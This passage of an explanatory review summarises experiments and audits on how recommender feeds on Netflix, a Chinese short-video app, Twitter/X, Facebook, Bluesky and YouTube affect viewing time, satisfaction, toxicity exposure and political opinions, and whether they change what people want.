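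The paper also states that recommendations drive about 80% of viewing on Netflix, which came to 97 billion hours in the first half of 2026. Removing them wouldn't necessarily cut viewing by 80%, because Netflix counts every title on the homepage as a recommendation, and some people who start a series there would otherwise have searched for it.

Aridor and colleagues treat the rise in viewing as a sign that the improved system served people better, since they could always have watched nothing. Their own model shows what this assumes. Each title has a value U to the viewer, and a recommendation adds a bonus b to its appeal:

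**appeal of a recommended title = U + b**

The viewer picks whatever has the most appeal, or does something else if nothing has an appeal above zero. Suppose a film has a U of −1 and b is 2. The viewer will watch it if Netflix recommends it, because the bonus raises its appeal to 1, and will otherwise skip it. If the bonus stands for the trouble of searching that a recommendation saves, as the researchers assume, the viewer is better off. If some of the bonus is the temptation of a film already on the screen, the viewer may have a worse evening, and Netflix will still record more viewing.

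### A sleep reminder that kept people up

In the spring of 2022, one of China's largest short-video apps ran a campaign for about a week to get people to go to bed. It asked 28 celebrities to record friendly videos of under 30 seconds telling viewers that it was late and they should sleep. For a random tenth of its users, the app raised these videos' ranking scores between 1 and 5 in the morning, until one had appeared in the person's feed.

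*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* compares 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the first group got a reminder, compared with 2% of the second. During the campaign, the first group's late-night use was 14.75% higher than the second group's, and its total use was 2.18% higher. Total use remained nearly 1% higher for another six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

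The researchers think the recommender had underestimated how much some people liked celebrity videos because it rarely showed them any. The reminders supplied the missing evidence, and the recommender then changed what it showed. After the campaign, the treated users' feeds contained slightly more games (up from 3.92% of recommendations to about 4.07%), anime and sport, and slightly less news and fewer videos about books. The celebrities' charm could have kept people up for a night, but a change in the feed weeks later is more likely to come from the recommender. It is harder to rule out that the videos also worked partly as advertisements for celebrity entertainment.

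Only about 16% of treated users saw a reminder because of the campaign. If those users account for the whole difference in late-night use, theirs nearly doubled. That is a surprisingly large effect for one short video, so repeating the experiment on another app would be a useful check.

The paper describes the result as a better match between people and videos. But all of its outcomes measure use, and someone still watching at four in the morning may regret it the next day. The recommendations could have met a neglected interest or exploited a weakness, and use would rise in either case. The experiment also suggests that a short test can mislead regulators about a safety feature. This feature was meant to reduce late-night use but increased it, and the increase outlasted the campaign by two months.

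### Whether people prefer what the ranking picks

Twitter's own experiments had found that its engagement-ranked feed kept people on the service longer than a chronological feed. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people also preferred the posts the engagement-ranked feed chose. The researchers recruited 806 American users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all these tweets in a single random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

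Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets to those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's tweets also left readers angrier (by 0.27 standard deviations) and a little happier (by 0.12).

These results give some support to both the critics and the sceptics. On average, people liked the posts in Twitter's ranked feed slightly more than those in an unranked one, and the ranking did not fill their feeds with posts they disliked. But it kept choosing political posts that people said they didn't want, presumably because people reacted to them. A feed ranked for engagement can therefore serve someone well on football and badly on politics. The ratings came from a survey in which people considered one tweet at a time, so they don't measure how people would feel after an hour on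 either feed.

Milli and colleagues next worked out what would happen if Twitter ranked tweets by these answers. They gave each tweet 1 point if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets of the twenty or so. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than those the algorithm chose, and they made people happier. The new feed reduced hostility almost entirely by dropping attacks on the reader's own side, but it also dropped many other tweets from political opponents. Attacks on those opponents remained about as common as in the algorithm's feed.

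Giving people what they ask for may therefore make their feeds more one-sided. The researchers found that breaking ties in favour of tweets that expressed no hostility partly remedied this. They had only about twenty tweets per person, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, but Twitter could have searched for polite tweets from the other side, which people might have welcomed.

### Hiding hostile posts

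In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested whether unpleasant posts hold people's attention, in an experiment that one of them describes in ProMarket. In the summer of 2022, 742 people installed a browser extension that worked on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For six weeks, it hid rude and hostile posts and comments from a randomly chosen group of participants. Software scored each item for toxicity from 0 to 1, and the extension hid those that scored 0.2 or more, which roughly means that at least two in ten people would find them toxic.

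People who no longer saw these posts spent about 9% less time on Facebook. A broader index of engagement across the three services fell by 0.054 standard deviations. The effect was strongest on Facebook, weaker on Twitter and weakest on YouTube. People spent some of the time on other services instead, such as Reddit.

Unlike the Chinese app's feeds, those on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube did not adapt. The extension hid toxic material from the treated group for six weeks, so they couldn't click on it, but the recommenders still selected as much of it for them as for everyone else.

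To find out whether the people who left earlier had lost anything, the researchers ran a separate survey experiment with 4,120 participants. People who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. The researchers also asked participants how much they would want to be paid to read similar posts in a later task. People should ask for more if they find the posts unpleasant, so this is a good way to separate what they will click on from what they will agree to read again. The results were mixed, but some toxic posts made people worse off even though they drew more clicks.

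### Feeds designed to be better

Hiding posts is a crude remedy, so other researchers have tried ranking them differently. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-month experiment around the 2024 election, in which 9,386 Americans kept a browser extension that could alter their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds. Participants saw either their usual feeds or one of five alternatives, most of which were meant to reduce hostility between political parties. One ranked compassionate and thoughtful posts higher and insults lower, another added news from 95 credible sources, and a third used posts that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.

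On average, the alternative rankings cut use of Facebook by 22 seconds a day and use of Reddit by 12 seconds, but raised use of X by 19 seconds. X's existing ranking therefore did not maximize the time these people spent on it. A company that refuses to change its feed because it expects users to leave may be wrong about how they would respond.

However, participants shown the new feeds reported slightly worse experiences on social media (by 0.038 standard deviations), and their wellbeing did not change. Most of the decline came from the feeds that added news or challenged stereotypes. News is often upsetting, and the researchers suggest that these feeds may also have pushed out posts from accounts people had chosen to follow. Ranking thoughtful posts higher and insults lower had no clear effect on people's experiences.

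These treatments were mild because the extension worked only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones, and because it started with the 30 to 50 posts each service had already picked. A company that rebuilt its whole feed could have a larger effect, for better or worse.

A smaller experiment on Bluesky, a service that lets outsiders build feeds, had a more encouraging result. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes how researchers assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the same election. The first was chronological, the second imitated the engagement ranking of X and Meta, and the third gave less prominence to people who post constantly and to posts likely to be toxic.

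Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content before the election and nearly 80% more after it. Yet it didn't significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. People with the third feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed did, but only after the election. These results may not apply to other platforms, because Bluesky's users lean left and the engagement feed, which the researchers built themselves, was probably worse at holding attention than one that a large company has tuned for years.

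A feed can also affect how people feel without changing what they do. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users, seeing more hostile political posts immediately made people sadder and angrier. It had no significant effect on how often they reposted or liked things, so a company tracking only those two measures would have missed the harm.

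| Change to the feed | Effect on use | What people reported |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement ranking in place of chronological order (Twitter) | More time, in the company's own tests | Posts slightly preferred overall, but political posts less wanted |
| Toxic posts hidden (Facebook, Twitter, YouTube) | 9% less time on Facebook | Mixed results, in a separate survey |
| Five alternative rankings (Facebook, Reddit, X) | Slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit, slightly more on X | Slightly worse experiences, with no change in wellbeing |
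| Less prominence for extreme posters (Bluesky) | No clear change in posting, liking or sharing | More enjoyment than with the engagement feed, after the election |

Use and satisfaction do not consistently move together, so neither can be used to measure the other. None of the results in the table measures compulsive use, and an average could hide a large change in the few people who scroll compulsively.

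### Autoplay, breaks and limits

These experiments changed which posts or shows people saw but left infinite scroll and autoplay in place. Netflix's test, for example, compared only versions of its recommender, so it can't show how much people watch because the next episode starts automatically.

On the Chinese app, a video repeats until the person swipes, yet the average user still gets about 400 videos and spends 1.8 hours on the app each day. Long sessions evidently don't require the next video to start automatically, at least when swiping takes so little effort. A rule that banned only this kind of autoplay might therefore do little to shorten sessions on short-video apps. It could have more effect on television series, where viewers would get a menu and a moment to think before the next episode.

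The evidence on time limits is more direct. In the *Digital Addiction* experiment, limits cut use among adults far more than TikTok's default prompt did among teenagers. But besides being older, the adults had chosen their limits and usually couldn't override them immediately. An experiment would have to vary these differences one at a time to show which mattered most.

The adults' limits are also better evidence about compulsion than any of the ranking experiments, because people gave up money to keep the tool that enforced those limits.

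A break is a gentler kind of limit. Saig and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, ask why a company that wants engagement would ever tell people to take one. Their answer borrows from ecology, in which predators that eat too many of their prey go hungry later. Here the user's interest is the prey. It feeds the habit of coming back for more, and heavy use runs it down:

**change in requests = requests × (β × interest × (1 − p) − α)**

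**change in interest = interest × (γ × (1 − interest) − δ × requests × (1 − p))**

A request is each time the person asks for something to watch, and p is the share of requests the app answers by suggesting a break. Interest ranges from 0 to 1. The constant β is how strongly good recommendations bring people back, α is how quickly the habit fades, γ is how quickly interest recovers, and δ is how much each video reduces interest.

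Both quantities eventually level off. Without breaks, an invented user for whom α is a quarter of β and γ is ten times δ settles at 7.5 requests a day and watches 7.5 videos. If the app answers half of all requests with a break, the user's interest recovers and requests settle at 10 a day, but only 5 lead to a video. A company that counted requests would see engagement rise by a third, although the user watched a third fewer videos.

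In this example, both sides could be content with the breaks. But Saig and Rosenfeld designed their method to maximise long-run engagement, so it suggests a break when doing so will bring the person back more often. Someone trying to give up an app might not want breaks chosen for that purpose. The researchers tested the method on simulated users built from two real datasets. Real people might ignore the suggestion, as many teenagers on TikTok presumably did, or open another app.

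### Buttons that people rarely press

Most feeds already let people object to a post, but outsiders can't easily tell how much difference this makes. X's published weights don't show how far one press of "not interested" changes X's predictions about later posts for that person, and the European Commission has preliminarily found that pressing TikTok's button may have no effect.

People rarely use such controls. *Compass*, which reviews earlier research on them, attributes this partly to the difficulty of seeing whether they have worked. The buttons also convey very little. Someone who taps "not interested" on a weight-loss video may be tired of the subject, dislike the presenter or have seen the video before. Someone who wants to get rid of the whole subject has to keep tapping and hope the system infers this.

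*Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (Milton, Runningen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar frustrations from workshops with 21 people who had anxiety, depression or post-traumatic stress disorder. Participants had theories about how their feeds worked but couldn't reliably connect what they did with what they saw next, or with how it made them feel. The researchers call this "entanglement". It is a particular problem for people who can't easily leave social media because they rely on it for support with their illness.

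When asked to design a better system, the workshop participants wanted a way to explain why they had engaged with a post, so that the system would not treat distress as interest. They also wanted more control over how much they consumed and what the feed contained. The workshops did not test whether these designs would help.

### Asking people what they want

Two recent prototypes let people describe the feed they want in their own words. *Compass* does this for Shorts, YouTube's short-video feed. A user might ask for more science facts and fewer video games. The software then adds and removes videos itself, and also imitates the behaviour of someone with those tastes so that YouTube's recommender will learn from it. The Costa Rican students trained TikTok in much the same way, but software can't be tempted into watching the video-game clips.

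The researchers tested the system with 15 people for ten days. Some used the full system, which asked them questions as they scrolled, and the rest used a version they had to prompt themselves. People with the full system wanted to see 49.3% of the videos in their feeds, compared with 20.3% for the others. They also changed their stated preferences an average of 11.5 times each, compared with 0.14 times in the other group, where many people forgot that the system was there.

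Fifteen people are too few for a reliable estimate, but the difference in how often people changed their preferences is large. It suggests that even a good settings page won't help most users unless something in the feed reminds them of it. This is relevant to Meta's settlement, which requires the company to keep reminding teenagers that they can choose a chronological feed. *Compass* also raised the share of viewing time spent on wanted videos from 21.0% to 58.7%. It was not designed to shorten sessions, and people could find it harder to stop watching a feed full of videos they want.

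In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied a different difficulty: people leave a lot out when they describe what they want. Someone may ask for funny posts without considering whether sarcasm counts, or for news without saying how much opinion they will tolerate. The researchers asked 400 people to describe their ideal Bluesky feed in writing. An AI interviewer then asked some of them what the feed was for, which topics belonged in it and which kinds of post would spoil it. The others got similar guidance in writing and revised their descriptions alone.

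Of the people who had the interview, 48% preferred the feed it produced, 29% preferred the one built from their first description and 23% had no preference. Those who revised alone were split almost evenly between their two feeds, so the interview helped more than the written guidance did.

This tests which posts people prefer when they stop to judge them, but not whether they would go back to the feed a month later. Bluesky users have made tens of thousands of custom feeds, some with tens of thousands of followers, but *Compass* notes that only a small fraction of people ever build one on the services that allow it. Someone who has agreed to spend time describing an ideal feed is also in a more reflective mood than someone who opens an app in bed at midnight.

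## Whether feeds change what people want

The AI safety researchers simulated users whose tastes a feed could change. Finding out whether real people's tastes change is harder, partly because "capturing preferences" can mean three things. A feed may narrow what people see, change what they choose when other options are available, or change what they value or believe. Someone whose feed fills up with running videos sees less of everything else. If they also start buying books about running instead of cookbooks, their choices have changed, and if they come to think everybody ought to run, their values have changed too. A feed that only narrows what people see should have little effect on them once it stops.

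### What a viewing log leaves out

Suppose running videos make up 10% of what a woman watches in January and 40% in June. She may have taken up running in March, and the recommender responded by showing her more of these videos. The recommender may have shown her more because similar users liked them, and she watched them because they were there. Or months of running videos may have given her a taste she would not otherwise have had. Her viewing history would look the same in each case, because a recommender both responds to people's tastes and supplies experiences that shape those tastes.

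Engineers still measure "preference drift" from logs. *MEMOIR* (2026), a paper about a recommender that tracks changes in behaviour, applies three measures to Amazon reviews: how much the mix of categories shifts between periods, how much a person's average rating varies, and what share of items is new to them. It measures the shift in categories with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which, with base-2 logarithms, is 0 when two periods have the same mix and 1 when they have no categories in common. The woman's change from 10% running videos to 40% gives a divergence of about 0.09, whatever caused the change. *MEMOIR* treats such figures as evidence that preferences evolve. That may be good enough for predicting a purchase, but a shop could produce the same figures by changing which products it displays, even if people's preferences stayed the same.

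People also have to try things to find out whether they like them. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026), a paper in economic theory, argues that what they learn depends on which things they experience together. If a feed shows chess only with one funny presenter, viewers can't tell whether they like chess or the presenter. They may choose chess videos for months because they wrongly believe they like chess. So even a lasting change in what people choose doesn't prove that what they value has changed.

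### The early YouTube audits

Most of the research concerns politics on YouTube, which drew the most alarm. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the New York Times that YouTube may be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century".

Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues made the first large attempt to test this in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019). They collected 330,925 videos from 349 channels and more than 72 million comments. They sorted the channels into ordinary media, the "Intellectual Dark Web" (academics and podcast hosts who discuss controversial subjects), the "Alt-lite" (people who flirt with white supremacist ideas but deny holding them) and the openly extreme "Alt-right".

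The researchers then followed the commenters from year to year. Some people had commented only on Intellectual Dark Web or Alt-lite videos in 2017. Of those the researchers could still track in 2018, about 12% had commented on an Alt-right video, compared with about 5% of people who had commented only on large media channels. Roughly 40% of those who commented on Alt-right videos in 2018 had come from the milder political channels.

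This is good evidence that people moved, but it doesn't show what moved them. The researchers also simulated a user who clicks at random on recommendations, starting from an Alt-lite channel. About one run in 25 reached an Alt-right channel within five clicks through recommended channels, compared with about one in 2,000 through recommended videos. These recommendations weren't based on anyone's viewing history, a weakness that *Systematic review* finds in most of the studies it covers on YouTube and problematic content. Another early audit, by Ledwich and Zaitsev, of 800 political channels reached the opposite conclusion. According to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024), they found that the algorithm favoured mainstream media and neutral content over extreme content.

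### What real viewers watched

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) examined the browsing records of 309,813 Americans from 2016 to 2019. In sessions of at least 20 videos, far-right videos were spread almost evenly, with slightly more near the start. If recommendations were drawing people towards the far right, these videos should have become more common as a session went on. People who mostly watched right-wing or far-right channels were also about three times as likely as the average user to visit far-right websites.

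Of far-right video views on YouTube, 41% came from outside websites, 36% followed another YouTube video, and 8% came from the YouTube homepage. The researchers use the 36% to judge how much the recommender could have contributed. But the homepage also consists largely of recommendations, so the recommender may have prompted 44% or more of the views.

Those records showed what people watched but not what YouTube had offered them. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) recorded both in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, using a browser extension that 1,181 American adults ran for a median of 133 days in the second half of 2020. The researchers counted a "rabbit hole" only when someone followed a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel while not subscribed to any channel of that type. This happened to 3% of participants and accounted for 0.01% of all video visits.

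Just 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels, and about 85% of views of those channels came from people who subscribed to at least one of them. People who had shown more hostility to women in a 2018 survey also watched more extremist videos in 2020, so their hostility predated the recorded viewing.

Sceptics can fairly cite this as evidence that demand drives viewing. But the study treats a subscription as a sign of demand, and people can subscribe to a channel because YouTube recommended it. Someone who subscribed to an extremist channel after a recommendation in 2018 would look in 2020 like someone who had sought it out.

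Chen and colleagues accept that susceptible people may have become radicalised before 2019, when YouTube changed its recommender. The company said the changes halved the watch time from recommendations of misinformation and "borderline" videos. Outsiders can't rerun the old system, so the later studies can't show whether Tufekci was right in 2018.

### Bots that let YouTube choose

In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues dealt with the lack of personalisation by training 100,000 automated accounts. Each account watched 100 videos of one political leaning before the researchers collected its recommendations. The top video on the homepage was very right-wing 65.5% of the time for very right-wing accounts, and very left-wing 58% of the time for very left-wing accounts.

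The accounts then followed YouTube's "up next" suggestion 20 times in a row. On a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), the average slant of the right-wing videos watched by very right-wing accounts rose only from 0.77 to 0.79. But the share of recommendations from conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic channels rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and 36% of accounts were shown at least one.

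This is strong evidence that YouTube narrows what partisans see, but automated accounts have no tastes, so it doesn't show whether the feed changes what people want. Audits also disagree about which side YouTube favours. Haroon and colleagues see signs of a right-wing bias, while *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, an audit with 360 bots, concludes the opposite. On TikTok, *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* reports that bots' feeds leaned Republican.

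Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to separate the recommender's influence from the user's. They took the viewing histories of 125 real people, most of them viewers of far-right channels. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos from that history. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had actually watched. The other three let YouTube decide, by playing the "up next" video or by picking at random from the sidebar or the homepage. The researchers calculated:

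**preference = partisanship of the person's videos − partisanship of the recommender's videos**

If the person's videos average 0.15 and the "up next" bot's average 0.10, the preference is the gap of 0.05, and the person would have seen milder videos by leaving the choice to YouTube. The researchers found positive gaps for all three ways of following recommendations, with the largest among the heaviest viewers of far-right videos.

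The researchers also had bots with a far-right history switch to moderate videos. Far-right suggestions had almost disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos, although a few remained on the homepage after 90. A viewer who starts watching different videos can therefore change most of their recommendations quite quickly.

None of this can detect a change in taste. The comparison with the bots removes only the effect of following current recommendations. The 125 people had already been using YouTube with its recommendations, so any tastes they had acquired from those recommendations count as their own preferences.

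### Twenty-three minutes of slanted recommendations

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured people's opinions directly in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a website that looked like YouTube and recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments on gun control and the minimum wage. In three of them, participants watched an opening video and then chose what to watch next from four real YouTube recommendations, up to five videos in total. Some people got balanced lists, with two videos from each side. Others got slanted lists, in which three of the four videos took the same side as the one they had just watched. The researchers surveyed everyone about a week before the session and again right after it. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

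The slanted lists changed what people watched. Liberal videos rose by 6 percentage points as a share of what liberals chose and fell by 12 points as a share of what conservatives chose. But random choices would have shifted by about 12 points, because the lists contained more videos from one side. The change in viewing is therefore not evidence that slanted lists made people want more of their own side's videos.

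The experiments hardly changed people's opinions. Both exceptions came from one of the minimum wage experiments, in which slanted lists made conservatives 0.03 points and one group of moderates 0.05 points more conservative on a scale from 0 to 1. In the fourth experiment, 1,032 people watched a fixed series of videos. A series that grew more extreme changed their opinions no more than one that stayed at the same level.

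These experiments are the best evidence against the idea that a rabbit hole converts ordinary viewers in one sitting. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that months of exposure could have a different effect, and that even samples this large could miss an effect on a small group of susceptible people.

### Seven weeks on X

Gauthier and colleagues ran a longer experiment. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 active American users of X to spend about seven weeks on either the chronological or the algorithmic feed, assigned at random. Before the experiment, 24% had been using the chronological feed and 76% the algorithmic one, so the researchers could test the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off separately.

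| | Began on chronological feed, stayed | Began on chronological feed, switched | Began on algorithmic feed, stayed | Began on algorithmic feed, switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

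People who switched the algorithm on moved in a conservative direction. They also gave higher priority to issues that Republicans emphasise, such as inflation, immigration and crime. On an index combining these opinions, the effect was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Their party loyalty, hostility to the other party and wellbeing did not change detectably. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these outcomes.

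The researchers trace the difference to the accounts people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic one contained more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organisations. People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists. After the experiment, their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the accounts they had added while it was on.

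This explanation is plausible but not proven. Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the researchers infer that its effects last by comparing two different groups. People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated. The result held after adjusting for such differences, but these people may also have cared more about controlling what they see, which the survey didn't measure. The data on followed accounts are also limited, because they include only 556 people who began on the chronological feed.

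The experiment doesn't show user tampering either. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged about 13,200 likes, compared with 2,800 in the chronological feed. A system optimised only for the user's next response could favour such popular posts, and their political effect could be a by-product.

### When the way out leads back

If a ranked feed changes who people follow, turning it off doesn't undo that change. A teenager who switches to Instagram's chronological feed after three years on the app will still see posts from accounts that the ranking helped select.

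This also affects how to read other experiments. When researchers working with Meta gave people a chronological feed during the 2020 election, they found no detectable effect on political attitudes. Because the participants kept their follow lists, that result is now weaker evidence of whether the algorithm had influenced them earlier.

*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* draws on hedonic adaptation, the psychological theory that people drift back to their usual opinions after a temporary change. On this view, people should recover their old preferences once they cut down on recommended content. But if they have changed which accounts they follow, those accounts could slow the recovery by continuing to supply the new material.

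But lasting influence isn't necessarily a trap. People may be glad to have found the accounts they follow, and they can unfollow one with a tap or two. The case for a trap would be stronger if people wanted to unfollow these accounts but didn't. The experiment on X did not test whether this happens.

### Films, music and celebrity videos

Researchers have less evidence about everyday tastes than about politics, although most of what people watch on YouTube isn't political. *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube* (2021) describes a long-term study which found that a film recommender offered people a slightly narrower range of films over time. To find out whether people's tastes had also narrowed, researchers would need to know what they picked when the recommender wasn't choosing for them.

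The better recommendations in Netflix's 2025 experiment moved viewing from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles, which probably made subscribers' viewing less alike. But the experiment doesn't show whether each person's taste became broader or narrower. Someone who watches a fifth Danish crime series instead of a worldwide hit has less viewing in common with other subscribers, and may also be watching a smaller range of things.

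The Chinese sleep-reminder campaign comes closest to a field experiment on whether feeds cause lasting changes in what people want, because people's feeds still differed weeks after it ended. But *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* suggests that the recommender had underestimated how much viewers liked celebrity entertainment. If so, the campaign changed the system's estimate of their taste rather than the taste itself.

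A music service could run a better test by randomly assigning listeners to different kinds of recommendations for six months, then turning off all recommendations and letting everyone search the same catalogue. If the groups soon listened to the same music, the recommendations had changed only what listeners were shown. If the groups kept choosing differently, the recommendations had changed what they liked or what they knew about. To tell which, the service could have both groups rate the same unfamiliar songs.

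### How much demand explains

Since 2019, American adults who watch far-right videos on YouTube have mostly been people who already wanted them, and the recommender seems to offer many of them something milder. Sceptics are therefore largely right about the claim that made YouTube notorious, that its recommendations radicalise viewers. But the evidence doesn't support the view that feeds in general merely reflect demand, because earlier feeds may have partly shaped what people want now.

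The tests also leave out many of the people and tastes that matter most. The participants in the X experiment and in Liu and colleagues' experiments were paid volunteers. The YouTube browsing studies recorded use on computers, while people watch short videos mostly on phones. None of these experiments followed 13-year-olds, whose interests are still forming. Political loyalties may be unusually hard to shift, and a feed might more easily change someone's taste in comedy or how thin they want to be.

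The political experiments also didn't test whether months on a feed make people want more of the feed itself. The *Digital Addiction* experiment comes closest. People kept using the apps less after the payments stopped, which suggests that using the apps had been sustaining some of the desire to use them. But the economists didn't change people's feeds, so the experiment can't show how much of that desire came from the recommender.
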